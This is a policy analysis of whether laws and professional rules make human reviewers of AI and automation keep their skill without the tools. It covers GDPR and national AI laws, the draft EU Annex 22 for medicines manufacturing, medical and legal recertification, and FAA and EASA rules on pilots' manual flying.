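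Article 13 could protect unassisted skill indirectly, because a lawyer who does most of the thinking herself keeps using that skill. But the law provides no way to measure whose work prevails. A lawyer who spends an hour correcting a contract that software drafted in a minute has spent more time on it than the software, but has perhaps done little of the reasoning. The article does not require her to show that she could have drafted the contract alone, and leaves that question to the rules of her profession.

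### Training in the United States, supervision in South Korea

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to give operators of high-impact AI enough training to interpret and act on its output and to manage its risks. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The requirement's heading mentions both training and assessment, but the memorandum prescribes no test or pass mark. Agencies had a year to implement the training requirement and the other minimum practices.

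An American agency can't avoid these duties by adding a reviewer, because a system can count as high-impact with or without human oversight. This removes the incentive, which Article 22 creates, to appoint a reviewer in name only, but it doesn't guarantee that the training works.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires human management and supervision of high-impact AI, which includes AI used in health care, recruitment and loan screening. The duty applies to businesses that develop this AI or offer products and services based on it. It does not apply to users, whom the Act defines separately as those who receive the products or services. The Act does not specify what the supervisor must know or be able to do. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

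### Measuring the reviewer in medicines factories

The most useful draft on performance is for medicines manufacturing. In July 2025, EU regulators and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international body of inspectorates, opened a consultation on *Annex 22*, a new AI annex to their guide to good manufacturing practice. It covers models that affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, for example by sorting products into "accept" and "reject".

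A manufacturer may test such a model less thoroughly if a human operator makes the final decision. It should then monitor the operator's training and "consistent performance" as it would for any other manual process, and keep records of the human review, which may have to cover every output. This industry already tests people who do manual work. For example, Annex 1 of the same guide, on sterile products, requires those who inspect containers by eye to requalify at least once a year on samples that include known defects.

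Annex 22 itself sets no interval or pass mark for this monitoring. It presumably takes place with the model on, since that is how the operator works, so it would measure oversight competence. It would measure this poorly if the model is nearly always right, because an operator who approves everything would have an excellent record unless the manufacturer inserted some errors into the cases.

The draft deals with unassisted human performance only when setting the standard a model must meet. A model must do at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how well that process performed. For instance, if human inspectors had been catching 95 of every 100 defective vials, the model would have to catch at least 95. The manufacturer could use that figure in later years to check its inspectors' skill, but the draft doesn't require this.

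None of this is binding yet. The draft drew about 1,300 comments, and the final text was expected by the end of the year, according to notes of a February 2026 meeting between the European Medicines Agency, or EMA (2026), and industry. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency held a workshop in the summer and was reassessing the draft's ban on generative AI in critical uses. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), last updated on 19 October, still lists the text as a draft.

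### The rules compared

| Rule | Competence named | Form of rule | Skill with the AI off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and the 2017 guidelines | Authority and competence to change the decision | Organisational duty, if the organisation wants the review to count | No |
| UK Articles 22A–22D and ICO draft guidance | None in the Act; in the draft, training and qualifications to understand the system | Organisational duty with a training element | No |
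| French decision 2018-765 DC | Mastery of the algorithm, enough to explain it | Organisational duty | Not expressly, but the authority can't decide appeals by algorithm alone |
| Italian Law 132/2025 | None for professionals | A limit on the use of AI, outside the four forms; a training rule for public bodies | No, though the professional's own work must prevail |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Training to interpret and act on the output | Training rule, binding on the agency | No |
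| South Korea's AI Basic Act | None; human supervision only | Organisational duty | No |
| Annex 22 (draft) | Adequate qualifications and consistent performance | Organisational duty with monitoring of performance | No, apart from a one-off baseline for the old process |

None of the seven laws requires a reviewer to prove that she can do the task without the AI. One reason is that most of them aim to keep a human answerable for decisions about people. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human whose contribution is necessary for any decision to be made from one who stands outside the process and can correct it. They note that many lawyers read Article 22 as requiring the first kind, but argue that oversight under the AI Act is of the second kind and needs real preparedness and capacity to intervene. A person can be necessary to a process simply because she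 has to sign, and signing makes her answerable even if she could not have reached the decision herself.

Another reason is that Article 22 applies to decisions as varied as loans, welfare benefits, job applications and drivers' accounts, and no single test of unassisted skill would suit them all. Annex 22 covers one industry, in which manufacturers already count defects and can give an operator prepared samples. It also lets the operator's work replace some testing of the model, so the operator's error rate becomes part of the evidence that the product is safe. An organisation also benefits from having a human reviewer under Article 22, but the guidelines do not call for a comparable measurement in return.

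Lawmakers may also have assumed that reviewers would bring the necessary skill from their training and earlier work. Italy's law relies on this assumption most clearly, since it protects the professional's share of the work without requiring a check that she can do it. As Bainbridge warned, the assumption holds for only one generation, and the laws in the table provide no other way for the next generation to gain the skill.

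## Do professional licences and continuing education protect skill without AI?

Most laws on automated decisions leave it to the professions to ensure that a reviewer can do the underlying work. Doctors, lawyers and accountants must prove their unassisted skill, but usually only once, in entrance examinations that exclude AI. After that, they keep their right to practise mainly by attending courses, reflecting on their work or collecting feedback. Many American medical specialists also take regular tests, but they can take them at home and look things up.

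### Entrance examinations

American medical students sit the United States Medical Licensing Examination in supervised test centres, without phones or internet access. Law graduates sit the bar examination under supervision too, on laptops with software that blocks other programs. Examiners introduced supervision long before today's AI, to keep out notes and outside help, but it also means that these examinations test what candidates can do unaided.

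The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a British body with students around the world, has struggled to keep AI out of examinations taken at home. It introduced remote examinations during the Covid pandemic, but since March 2026 it has held its scheduled examinations in centres, except in countries that have none, according to ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*. The FAQs attribute the change to evolving technology and do not mention AI. But ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, said that cheating methods had outpaced the safeguards, and ACCA described the rise of AI tools as a "tipping point", according to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026).

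Most students already took their exams at a centre, so the change affects only a minority, and ACCA's explanation doesn't include figures on how many had cheated. Still, ACCA had used remote invigilators and a series of security checks, and decided that these weren't enough. A regulator that wanted to test working professionals at home without AI would have the same problem.

The result of an entrance examination also goes out of date. A lawyer who qualifies at 25 may practise for forty years, and her result is no evidence of how well she could draft alone after ten years of letting software write her first drafts.

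### Renewal by hours, reflection and feedback

The requirements for staying in practice vary a good deal, but none of those below includes a routine examination.

| Who | What they must do |
|---|---|
| Doctor licensed in California | 50 hours of continuing education every two years |
| Experienced lawyer in New York | 24 hours every two years, including four on ethics and one on cybersecurity, privacy and data protection |
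| ACCA member on the standard route | 40 units a year, each worth about an hour, of which 21 must be verifiable |
| Solicitor in England and Wales | Reflect on her practice, address any learning needs and declare each year that she has done so |
| Doctor in the UK | An annual appraisal, and revalidation every five years |

Continuing education requirements are training rules. A New York lawyer could spend most of her required hours on courses about AI tools or changes in tax law, and no one would check whether she could still write a contract unaided.

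In 2016, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, stopped counting hours of continuing education. A conscientious solicitor now has to do more, because she must think about what she does badly rather than just find sixteen hours of courses, but this approach depends on her noticing her weaknesses. *Best Practices for Longitudinal Assessment in Continuing Certification* (2025), a set of guidelines from the American medical specialty boards, lists the inadequacy of self-assessment among the main scientific reasons for testing doctors regularly. Someone who always works with AI has few chances to find out what she can no longer do without it.

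Revalidation, which the UK's General Medical Council (GMC) introduced in 2012, is based on a doctor's actual work. At her appraisals she discusses her continuing education, quality improvement work, significant incidents, complaints and compliments, and feedback from colleagues and patients. A senior doctor called a responsible officer then recommends to the GMC whether to renew her licence. An endoscopist might include her adenoma detection rate, which is much better evidence of skill than a course certificate. But if she does most of her examinations with AI, the rate measures their combined performance. A decline like the one in the Polish centres would show up only if her hospital kept separate figures for the examinations she did without AI.

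When there is already concern about a doctor, the GMC can also order a performance assessment, which may include a knowledge test and simulated cases. Software that masks a doctor's mistakes could delay that concern until the software fails.

### The tests that American specialists take at home

American doctors can also hold a specialty certificate, which is separate from the state licence. The law does not require one, but close to 800,000 doctors maintain certification through the 24 boards of the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS), according to *Best Practices*. Most boards once issued certificates for life, but by the mid-2000s all the boards had switched to certificates that expire. Doctors then typically had to pass a supervised examination about every ten years, which tested mostly unassisted skill.

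Many doctors disliked the ten-yearly exam, finding it expensive and remote from their work. Others thought ten years was too long to wait to find out who had fallen behind. In 2014 the anaesthesiologists' board began sending its doctors a few questions at a time throughout the certification period, and by 2023 eighteen boards offered this kind of longitudinal assessment, some as the only option. Doctors get the correct answer and an explanation after each question, so they also learn from the assessment.

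The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) sends doctors 600 questions over five years. They must open at least 500, and they have five minutes for each plus a small reserve of extra time. A doctor who fails keeps her certificate at first but must pass the traditional examination the following year, according to ABIM's *FAQs*. Fierce Healthcare's *ABIM* reported that 80% of the board's doctors were choosing the new question format. *Protecting the Validity of Assessment*, by the board's president, McDonald (2026), reported that nearly 90,000 were taking part by February 2026.

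The board's code of conduct lets doctors use written resources, printed or electronic, "as I would in my normal day-to-day practice", but forbids help from other people. This rule has become awkward to apply to AI. According to ABIM's *Internal Medicine Board Meeting Summary Spring 2026* (2026), McDonald explained at a meeting in May 2026 that doctors may use any resource they would consult in practice, other than another person, but that copying full questions and answer choices into an AI engine breaks the code and the board's copyright.

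The rule therefore bans one way of using AI, mainly to keep the questions secret. Suppose a question describes a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and asks which drug to give her. The doctor may not paste it into a chatbot. A closely reworded version would probably break the rule too, since ABIM also forbids adapting questions or transmitting any part of them. But a doctor who normally uses a chatbot at work can apparently ask it which blood-pressure drugs are safe in pregnancy. In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), 81% of physicians reported using AI at work, roughly twice the 2023 figure, according to JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence*.

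ABIM looks for suspicious patterns in the answers and monitors AI tools and online forums for leaked questions. It has suspended a small number of doctors from the assessment and sent the worst offenders to a supervised examination. These methods are aimed at people who share questions or have seen them before, and seem much less likely to catch someone who privately asks a chatbot about the topic.

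Other boards have similar rules. The American Board of Emergency Medicine (ABEM) gives emergency doctors open-book modules. Each module has a four-hour limit, a pass mark of 84% and up to three attempts. Doctors must work alone but may use standard resources, and the August 2026 version of ABEM's *MyEMCert Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* includes other doctors' advice to use the tools they would normally use on a shift. ABEM's cheating rules, in its *Policy on Examination Irregularities for Continuing Certification Assessments* (2024), forbid working with another individual and transmitting questions but do not mention AI. The American Board of Pediatrics allows the internet, books and journals, according to its *Why MOCA Peds?* (2024).

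There is a good case for open-book tests. Doctors look things up at work, and knowing when to do so is part of being competent. The five-minute limit also makes it hard for a doctor who knew nothing to find every answer in a textbook. The limit is much less effective against a doctor using a chatbot, which can retrieve facts and reason from the details of a case within seconds.

Allowing "normal" resources also makes the scores harder to compare. *Best Practices* notes that a pass-or-fail decision is most valid when everyone has the same time and access to resources. One doctor may answer from memory and another with AI, and the board cannot tell from their scores which of them could manage alone. The boards' task forces approved their security guidelines in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

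Family doctors' certification scores had started to rise even before AI could have had much effect. Their board replaced a one-day examination of 300 questions with 25 questions a quarter, as AAFP's *Family medicine board certification and CME* describes. Virani, Fleischer and Peterson used the board's data from 2008 to 2023 to predict how doctors would have scored on the old examination, and found that the new format was associated with higher scores, according to Almanac's *Changes in Family Medicine Certification Examination Performance in Longitudinal Assessment* (2025). The comparison can't show whether the doctors learned more from regular questions or benefited from having more time and their reference books.

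The traditional ABIM examination is closer to a test of unassisted skill. Doctors take it in a test centre and cannot bring their own AI tools, though since 2018 the board has let them consult UpToDate, an online medical reference. For most of the board's doctors, however, it is now a fallback if they fail the easier format or break its rules.

Some boards have also begun to merge the test with the older requirement to attend courses. Since January 2026, dermatologists who take part successfully in their longitudinal assessment no longer have to report continuing-education credits separately, according to ABMS. ABIM awards points for using internet search tools that support clinical decisions. If such a tool runs on AI, a doctor could earn points towards renewing her certificate by asking it about her patients.

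### Will the boards test how doctors use AI?

A board could also test oversight competence, for example by showing doctors AI output that contains errors. McDonald told the May 2026 meeting that responsible use of AI may become part of ABIM's assessments as it becomes essential to standard practice. The American Board of Radiology (ABR) has said it can't yet do this because hospitals' use of AI varies too much for it to set a standard level of knowledge and skill. ABR accepts that it will be responsible for testing them once AI is an expected part of effective practice.

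The American Board of Radiology has not addressed what to do about skills that AI might replace. The board's *AI Presents Opportunities and Challenges for Medical Specialty Boards* explains that when its governors discussed AI in 2026, they treated software that interprets images in place of a radiologist as out of scope and concentrated on how the board's own staff and volunteers should use AI. That is a reasonable place for a certifying body to start, but it leaves open whether radiologists in 2035 will still have to show that they can read a scan without AI.

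### Duties to learn AI and duties to work without it

Professional bodies have published a good deal about AI since 2024, most of it about learning to use and supervise the technology.

The main text on AI for American lawyers is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024. The ABA's model rules already required lawyers to have the knowledge and skill that a case reasonably requires, and to keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. The opinion applies these duties to generative AI, so lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, though they need not become experts. They must also verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task, and may not rely on AI alone to advise clients or negotiate their claims. The opinion is advisory, since the states make the binding rules.

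Understanding the tool is AI literacy, and verifying its output is oversight competence. The opinion does not separately require lawyers to keep practising without AI, but one of its examples assumes that they can. In that example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts does not necessarily have to read them all. She can rely on the tool if she has previously read a smaller set herself, compared her reading with the summaries and found the summaries accurate. This check works only if she can read a contract well enough to notice what a summary has left out, and nothing in the procedure would reveal that she had lost that skill.

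The ABA also thought it conceivable that lawyers would one day have to use AI to do certain tasks competently. The same duty of competence could then push lawyers to use it, a possibility also being debated in medical malpractice.

States have added education requirements of their own. Florida has required lawyers to take three hours of technology courses every three years since 2017, and New York added a one-hour requirement on cybersecurity and data protection in 2023. These rules cover more than AI, though a course on AI can often count towards a technology requirement. They require lawyers to learn about technology but do not require them to practise without it.

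Medicine has taken a similar approach. In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, adopted guidance that focuses on AI education and accountability. Under the guidance, doctors who use AI remain responsible for their decisions and should be ready to explain why they followed or rejected a recommendation. In November 2025 the AMA adopted a policy on AI literacy. It will develop model learning objectives and teaching materials for medical schools and make more courses available to practising doctors. The AMA describes this as education in how the tools work, what their limits are and how they can support care.

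The AMA's 2026 statements protect doctors' authority but not their skill. In June its delegates adopted policies to keep AI under physician oversight (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026). In August it published a framework that insists on doctors' central role in patient care, according to *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026). A doctors' association has an obvious interest in this position, though that doesn't make it wrong.

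The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, comes closest to a duty of retained competence. Its October 2025 statement says, under "maintenance of competencies", that delegating tasks to AI must not erode the human capability needed for safe care, or for continuing care when AI is unavailable or unreliable. The WMA says health-care organisations should support this with education, refresher training on simulators, periodic skills maintenance and documented procedures for system failures. It also says clinicians should be able to appraise and override the AI and, when necessary, "perform essential tasks independently".

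WMA (2025) asks for mandatory continuing education to maintain AI literacy. It is less strict about unassisted skill, which it asks organisations to help maintain without specifying which tasks are essential, how well a doctor must do them or how anyone would check. The WMA has no power over licences, so its recommendations will matter only if national regulators or hospitals adopt them.

Another part of the same statement could make it harder to check whether clinicians have kept their skills. The WMA wants organisations to use identifiable data that AI systems collect about clinicians only for clinical, educational or quality-improvement purposes that those clinicians have agreed to, and never to penalise them. With a doctor's agreement, a hospital could use the software's logs to show her that she had begun to accept nearly every suggestion, but not to take her off the rota. The WMA's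 worry about surveillance is fair, but regulators would need another basis for acting on a loss of skill.

### The evidence on courses and recertification

Continuing education courses modestly change what health professionals do. *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (Forsetlund et al., 2021), a Cochrane review of 215 studies involving more than 28,000 health professionals, found that educational meetings improved compliance with the desired practice by about 6.8 percentage points and patient outcomes by about 3.3 points, compared with no intervention. The desired practice was typically something like following a guideline on prescribing or testing. A doctor can follow a guideline as soon as she learns of it, but finding a faint tumour on an image takes practice, so the result is only weak evidence that courses maintain such skills. There is no comparable body of trials on courses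 for lawyers or accountants.

The evidence on recertification is weaker because nobody has randomly assigned doctors to it, but the end of lifetime certificates created a natural experiment. *Association Between Imposition of a Maintenance of Certification Requirement and Ambulatory Care–Sensitive Hospitalizations and Health Care Costs* (Gray et al., 2014) compared internists who first certified in 1991, and so had to renew, with those who certified in 1989 and were exempt. The study followed their Medicare patients before and after the 1991 group's renewal date. Hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented changed by about the same amount in both groups. Annual costs per patient grew by $167 less among the doctors who had to renew, a difference of about 2.5% of the average cost.

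A smaller study in the same year also found no benefit to quality. Hayes and colleagues (2014), in *Association Between Physician Time-Unlimited vs Time-Limited Internal Medicine Board Certification and Ambulatory Patient Care Quality*, compared 105 doctors at four hospitals for American veterans. Doctors with time-limited certificates did not differ significantly from doctors with lifetime certificates on any of ten measures, such as control of blood pressure. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a small effect. Some doctors with lifetime certificates also keep up their skills, so neither study shows what would happen if all doctors stopped doing so.

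Examination scores themselves seem to be more informative. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes*, Gray and colleagues (2024) linked the scores of 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors to about 455,000 admissions of Medicare patients. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter were 8% less likely to die within seven days than those whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. About 3.5% of patients died in that time, so the difference is roughly three deaths per thousand admissions. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors during training did not predict these outcomes.

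The study was observational, and the doctors with higher scores may have differed in other ways. It also concerned the initial certification examination, which doctors take in a test centre without AI. Still, its findings are a reason to take supervised examinations seriously, and some reason to doubt that appraisal by senior colleagues, which British revalidation relies on, could replace them.

An open-book test taken at home may not predict outcomes as well as the earlier format did. *Best Practices* expects certification to remain linked to better care after the change, and suggests that frequent testing may even strengthen the link, but calls for research to find out. That research would be harder to do now than when the boards changed the format, because a doctor's score may partly reflect the AI she consulted.

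## How do aviation rules specify skill without automation?

Aviation regulators require pilots to practise or demonstrate a few tasks by hand, whereas American medical boards let specialists take their regular tests with most of the resources they use at work. Pilots get little practice at flying by hand on ordinary flights. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, estimates that airline pilots use automation 90% of the time. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reported that the FAA had no industry-wide data to confirm this estimate.

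Flying "by hand" can mean flying with some automation or with none. An airliner's autopilot steers the aircraft, its autothrottle adjusts engine power to hold a speed, and its flight director shows the pilot where to steer to follow the programmed path. The auditors call a flight "manual" if the autopilot is off but the pilot still uses the flight director and autothrottle, and "full manual" only if all three are off. A pilot who follows the flight director perfectly could still struggle if it failed, because she would then have to work out from the basic instruments what the aircraft was doing and what to do next.

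Malaysia's aviation authority, CAAM, avoids this ambiguity by naming the aid in its form for pilots' checks, *Application Report Form REV 1 Multi crew Operations Aeroplane Pilot Proficiency Check* (2021). The form is more precise than the American rules, with one line for an approach flown "manually, with flight director" and another for an approach flown with the autopilot.

### Three American rules

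Section 121.423 of the US aviation regulations (eCFR, *Pilots*) is a training rule for airline pilots. These pilots must also take a performance test called a proficiency check. Section 121.441 (FAA, *Proficiency checks*) sets the check's timing and consequences, and *Appendix F to Part 121* of the Code of Federal Regulations sets its content. Section 61.57(c) (eCFR, *Recent flight experience*), which applies mainly to pilots outside the airlines, is a recent-practice rule for flying on instruments, which pilots do when cloud or poor visibility prevents them from navigating by sight.

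| | Training, section 121.423 | Airline check, section 121.441 | Instrument practice, section 61.57(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Slow flight, loss of reliable airspeed, instrument departure and arrival, and recovery from upsets, full stalls and bounced landings | A long list of manoeuvres from take-off to landing | Six instrument approaches, plus holding patterns and tracking a course |
| Automation | "Manually controlled" for slow flight, loss of airspeed, and departure and arrival | "Manually controlled" for one approach with a failed engine | Not mentioned |
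| Tolerance | "Satisfactorily complete" | Proper control within the approved procedures, with few numbers | None |
| Interval | 24 months, or 36 for bounced landings | 12 months for captains, plus a check or simulator course every 6 months | 6 months |
| Examiner | None | FAA or an approved check pilot | None; the pilot keeps a log |
| Consequence of not complying | She may not fly for an airline | She may not fly for an airline until she passes | She may not command a flight on instruments |

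The training rule is the most explicit about automation. The FAA adopted it in November 2013 and gave airlines until 2019 to comply. Pilots must practise handling slow flight and upsets in a simulator of at least Level C, the second-highest of the FAA's four grades. Slow flight means flying just above the speed at which the wings stall, or stop producing enough lift. In an upset, the aircraft is at a dangerous angle, such as with its nose steeply raised.

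This rule does not require anyone to measure how well a pilot flies. It sets no limits on deviations from the intended height or speed and does not require an independent examiner, though an instructor must guide the pilot through recovery from a full stall. An FAA advisory circular adds recommended practices for upset training, drawn from those of manufacturers, airlines, unions and training organisations. The rule does not define "manually controlled", so its wording leaves unclear whether the flight director may stay on.

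### What the airline check tests

The airline check applies the words "manually controlled" to only one task. The examiner simulates an engine failure, and the pilot must then fly at least one approach by hand using the instrument landing system, which guides aircraft to the runway by radio beams. The failure should begin before the final approach and must last until the pilot lands or completes the procedure for abandoning the landing. Appendix F also defines where an instrument approach begins and ends, so the pilot can't comply by flying only the last few seconds by hand. The examiner may waive some other manoeuvres, such as steep turns, but not this one.

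For most of the remaining list, the appendix does not specify how much automation the pilot may use. Some items require hand flying anyway. At the time of the audit, for instance, pilots could not use the autopilot below 500 feet after take-off unless the FAA had approved a lower height. The check also includes a departure and an arrival, but the appendix does not require the pilot to fly them "manually", and the examiner may waive one of them. An airline pilot therefore has to practise both by hand in training but may be able to use the autopilot for them in the check.

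Pilots must also show during the check that they can use the autopilot and other systems properly, though the examiner decides how many systems to include. The check therefore tests the ability to work with automation separately from the ability to fly without it.

Appendix F sets few numerical tolerances, though some numbers define the task, such as a 45-degree bank for a steep turn. Otherwise the pilot must show good judgement and "proper control" of speed, height and direction within the limits of the aircraft's manual and the airline's procedures. This lets an examiner allow for a gust of wind or an aircraft that is hard to handle, but two examiners may disagree about the same flight. The result depends heavily on the check pilots who conduct these tests. The FAA's *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024) describes them as pilots whom the agency has approved for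 their knowledge, experience and ability to evaluate others.

If a pilot fails a manoeuvre, the examiner may give her extra training on the spot and let her try again. She might therefore pass because of coaching she would not have in an emergency. If she still can't perform satisfactorily, she must not fly for the airline and the airline must not use her. Because the duty falls on both, each has a reason to keep track of the date of the check.

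Captains must take a full check every year. Other pilots need either a check or a simulated airline flight used for training every 24 months, and either a check or any approved simulator course every 12 months. Read literally, section 121.441 allows a first officer, the second pilot, to keep working indefinitely on training alone. The first officer may therefore have a less demanding testing schedule than the captain, despite being the person most likely to take over if the captain is incapacitated.

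### Do approaches on autopilot count?

Section 61.57(c) requires a pilot to fly six approaches without the help of an outside view, either in real instrument weather or with a device that limits her view. She may also fly them in an approved simulator. The rule does not require her to switch off the autopilot.

Approaches flown on autopilot probably count toward the instrument experience required by section 61.57(c). In March 2015, the FAA issued a legal interpretation of section 61.51, which covers how pilots log flying time. It treated using and managing the autopilot as equivalent to manipulating the controls. In *Logging flight time and instrument experience when the autopilot is engaged*, Jared Allen, a lawyer at the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), infers that a pilot using the autopilot also "performs" an approach under section 61.57(c). This is his reading, not an FAA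 ruling on that section, but it follows naturally from the agency's reasoning. He still suggests that pilots fly a few practice approaches by hand.

The same interpretation weakens wording that looks stricter. Before carrying passengers, a pilot must have made three take-offs and three landings in the past 90 days as "sole manipulator of the flight controls". The FAA has decided that almost the same phrase in section 61.51 includes time on autopilot. If the phrase has the same meaning in both places, the passenger rule requires only that nobody else was flying, although most readers would take it to require flying by hand. A regulator who wants the automation off has to require that explicitly.

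Airline captains who meet the airline rules are exempt from section 61.57, but section 121.439, in eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, similarly requires them to make three take-offs and landings every 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly. The section does not mention manual control and allows pilots to do all of them in a simulator. Nobody has to judge how well a pilot flies under this section unless she falls behind. She must then make three more take-offs and landings under a check pilot's supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure, and the check pilot must certify that she is proficient.

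An instrument pilot who has not met the practice requirement for more than six months must pass an instrument proficiency check, which an authorised instructor may give. The check must cover the relevant parts of the FAA's certification standards.

The clearest American wording on working without an aid is for night vision goggles. Section 61.57(f) defines "aided" night flight as flight in which the pilot uses goggles to see the ground and "unaided" flight as flight without them. To carry passengers while using goggles, a pilot must have gone from aided to unaided flight and back three times in the previous two months or pass a proficiency check. The rule names the device and requires the pilot to fly without it, including the transition, when she has to adjust to losing it. It does not set a standard for how well she must fly.

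A rule for radiologists could borrow this wording. It could define unaided reading as reading with the software's marks and scores hidden, and require radiologists to switch between aided and unaided reading during a session.

### Competencies instead of manoeuvres

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) offers airlines evidence-based training as an alternative to a fixed list of manoeuvres. If the national authority approves, a programme of simulator sessions replaces two traditional checks, one for the airline and one for the pilot's licence. EASA says the aim is to maximise learning and minimise formal checking.

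Instructors grade pilots on a set of competencies. European airlines can use the nine that EASA lists. Eight come from an international manual, and the ninth is application of knowledge. One of the nine covers controlling the aircraft's path by hand, and another covers controlling it through automation. The others include communication, workload management and decision-making.

A session starts with an evaluation in which the crew fly a realistic scenario, such as an autopilot failure during a diversion to another airport. The instructor grades each pilot on each competency, using a list of observable behaviours. A captain might manage the workload well but let the speed wander while flying by hand. She would get a good grade for workload management and a poor one for manual flying, and further training could concentrate on her manual flying.

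Assessing pilots in scenarios, with separate grades for manual control and use of automation, has two advantages over a list of manoeuvres. Separate grades stop a pilot's skill with automation from hiding poor manual control. Scenarios can also surprise her, whereas a pilot who knows that an engine will fail during her check can prepare for it. The auditors cite a 2013 study from NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, which compared pilots' responses to abnormal events under the predictable conditions common in airline training and under less predictable ones. It found that what pilots had practised might not carry over well to real flights.

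However, how much hand flying the manual grade is based on depends on the scenario. If the crew keep the autopilot on for most of the session, the instructor sees little hand flying to grade. The session also has to give time to all nine competencies. An airline that used this approach to protect manual skill would have to make sure each pilot flew by hand long enough to reveal a weakness.

### The 2016 audit

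The Inspector General's auditors examined how well the FAA oversaw American airlines' training in manual flying and in monitoring automation. Between March 2014 and November 2015 they visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81, and reviewed 19 simulator training plans. They interviewed pilots, managers and FAA inspectors. The members of Congress who requested the audit were concerned about several accidents, including the 2013 crash of an Asiana airliner at San Francisco, whose crew had misunderstood the automation and let the aircraft get too slow.

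The auditors found that the FAA could not tell how often pilots flew by hand. Only two of the nine airlines analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot. None of the airlines specified how much time pilots had to spend on manual skills in initial simulator training. In January 2013 the FAA had encouraged airlines to promote manual flying, but it had not checked whether they did. Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it in "low-threat" environments, but its managers said that their pilots rarely or never flew in such environments.

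Pilots could meet the FAA's requirements for take-offs, landings and abnormal events with varying amounts of automation. A pilot who conducted evaluations for the agency told the auditors that most people switched on the autopilot as soon as they could during a check, to reduce the risk of a mistake. Passing a check this way reveals little about what a pilot can do without the autopilot.

The audit also cites a study published by the Flight Safety Foundation in 2010, in which 30 experienced American airline pilots flew with only basic instruments. They needed a score of 4 out of 5 to meet the FAA's standard, but their averages ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns (the loops aircraft fly while waiting to land) to 3.2 for take-offs. About 80% had said that they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. They were presumably up to date with their regular checks, which seldom or never required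 them to fly with so little help. The study was small and doesn't show whether the pilots had once been better, but its results are a reason not to rely on pilots' own estimates of their skill.

Supervision of pilot monitoring was also weak. Only five of the 19 training plans specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said the only way they knew to assess whether a pilot was monitoring the aircraft was to listen for the calls that pilots make to each other. The auditors pointed out that an examiner could change an autopilot setting and see whether the pilot noticed. This would directly test oversight competence, much as adding known errors to a radiologist's software would.

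The auditors showed that the FAA, as the supervisor, couldn't tell how well pilots flew by hand. They did not test any pilots, so their findings don't establish whether pilots flew badly.

### What the FAA did next

The Inspector General recommended that the FAA define measures for training and evaluating monitoring, and develop standards for deciding whether pilots get enough opportunity to practise and demonstrate manual skills. The FAA agreed only in part to the recommendation on monitoring. It objected to basing training on metrics, but promised guidance on pilots' monitoring duties by the end of January 2017. It accepted the recommendation on manual skills, but argued that its 2013 training rule already met that recommendation. The Inspector General left both recommendations open, partly because the FAA had not explained how it knew the new training would be enough.

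The FAA published its guidance on monitoring in January 2017. In 2022 it issued an advisory circular on managing the flight path, which covers manual flying, automation and monitoring together. Advisory circulars recommend ways to train pilots and comply with the rules, but don't bind airlines as regulations do.

The manual training in section 121.423 is now mandatory, which is an improvement on the encouragement the FAA gave airlines in 2013. Every airline pilot must practise the listed manoeuvres by hand every two or three years, but neither that section nor the rules on the airline check require airlines to record how much their pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights. The words "manually controlled" still apply to only one approach in the check.

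### EASA's levels of AI

American rules on manual flying deal with automation that regulators have known for decades. EASA has also considered AI systems that are only now entering aviation, for pilots and for others such as air traffic controllers and maintenance inspectors. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, sorts AI systems by what they do and by how much authority the user keeps.

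| Level | What the system does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the user gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user decide, for example by suggesting a radio frequency | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts, while the user can check every decision and override it | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts more independently, while the user supervises and can intervene in every action | Partial |
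| 3A | Acts on its own, while the user can override it after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Acts with no user involved | None |

Each system has a fixed level based on the most it can do, even if it often does less. When in doubt, the company should choose the higher level. The 2024 paper has objectives only for Levels 1 and 2.

Several of these objectives concern people's competence. Under Objective ET-07, the applicant (the body seeking approval for the AI system) should identify the new skills people will need to work with the system. The applicant should compare those people's previous work with what the new system will require, then fill any gaps with theoretical and practical training and a period of on-the-job mentoring. The objective covers AI literacy and part of oversight competence.

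Objective ET-02 aims to prevent overreliance. In its paper, EASA treats reliance as acceptable only if the user can still oversee the system, and asks for tests to verify that she can. EASA thus expects evidence of oversight competence before it approves the system. Article 14 of the AI Act does not set out such a test.

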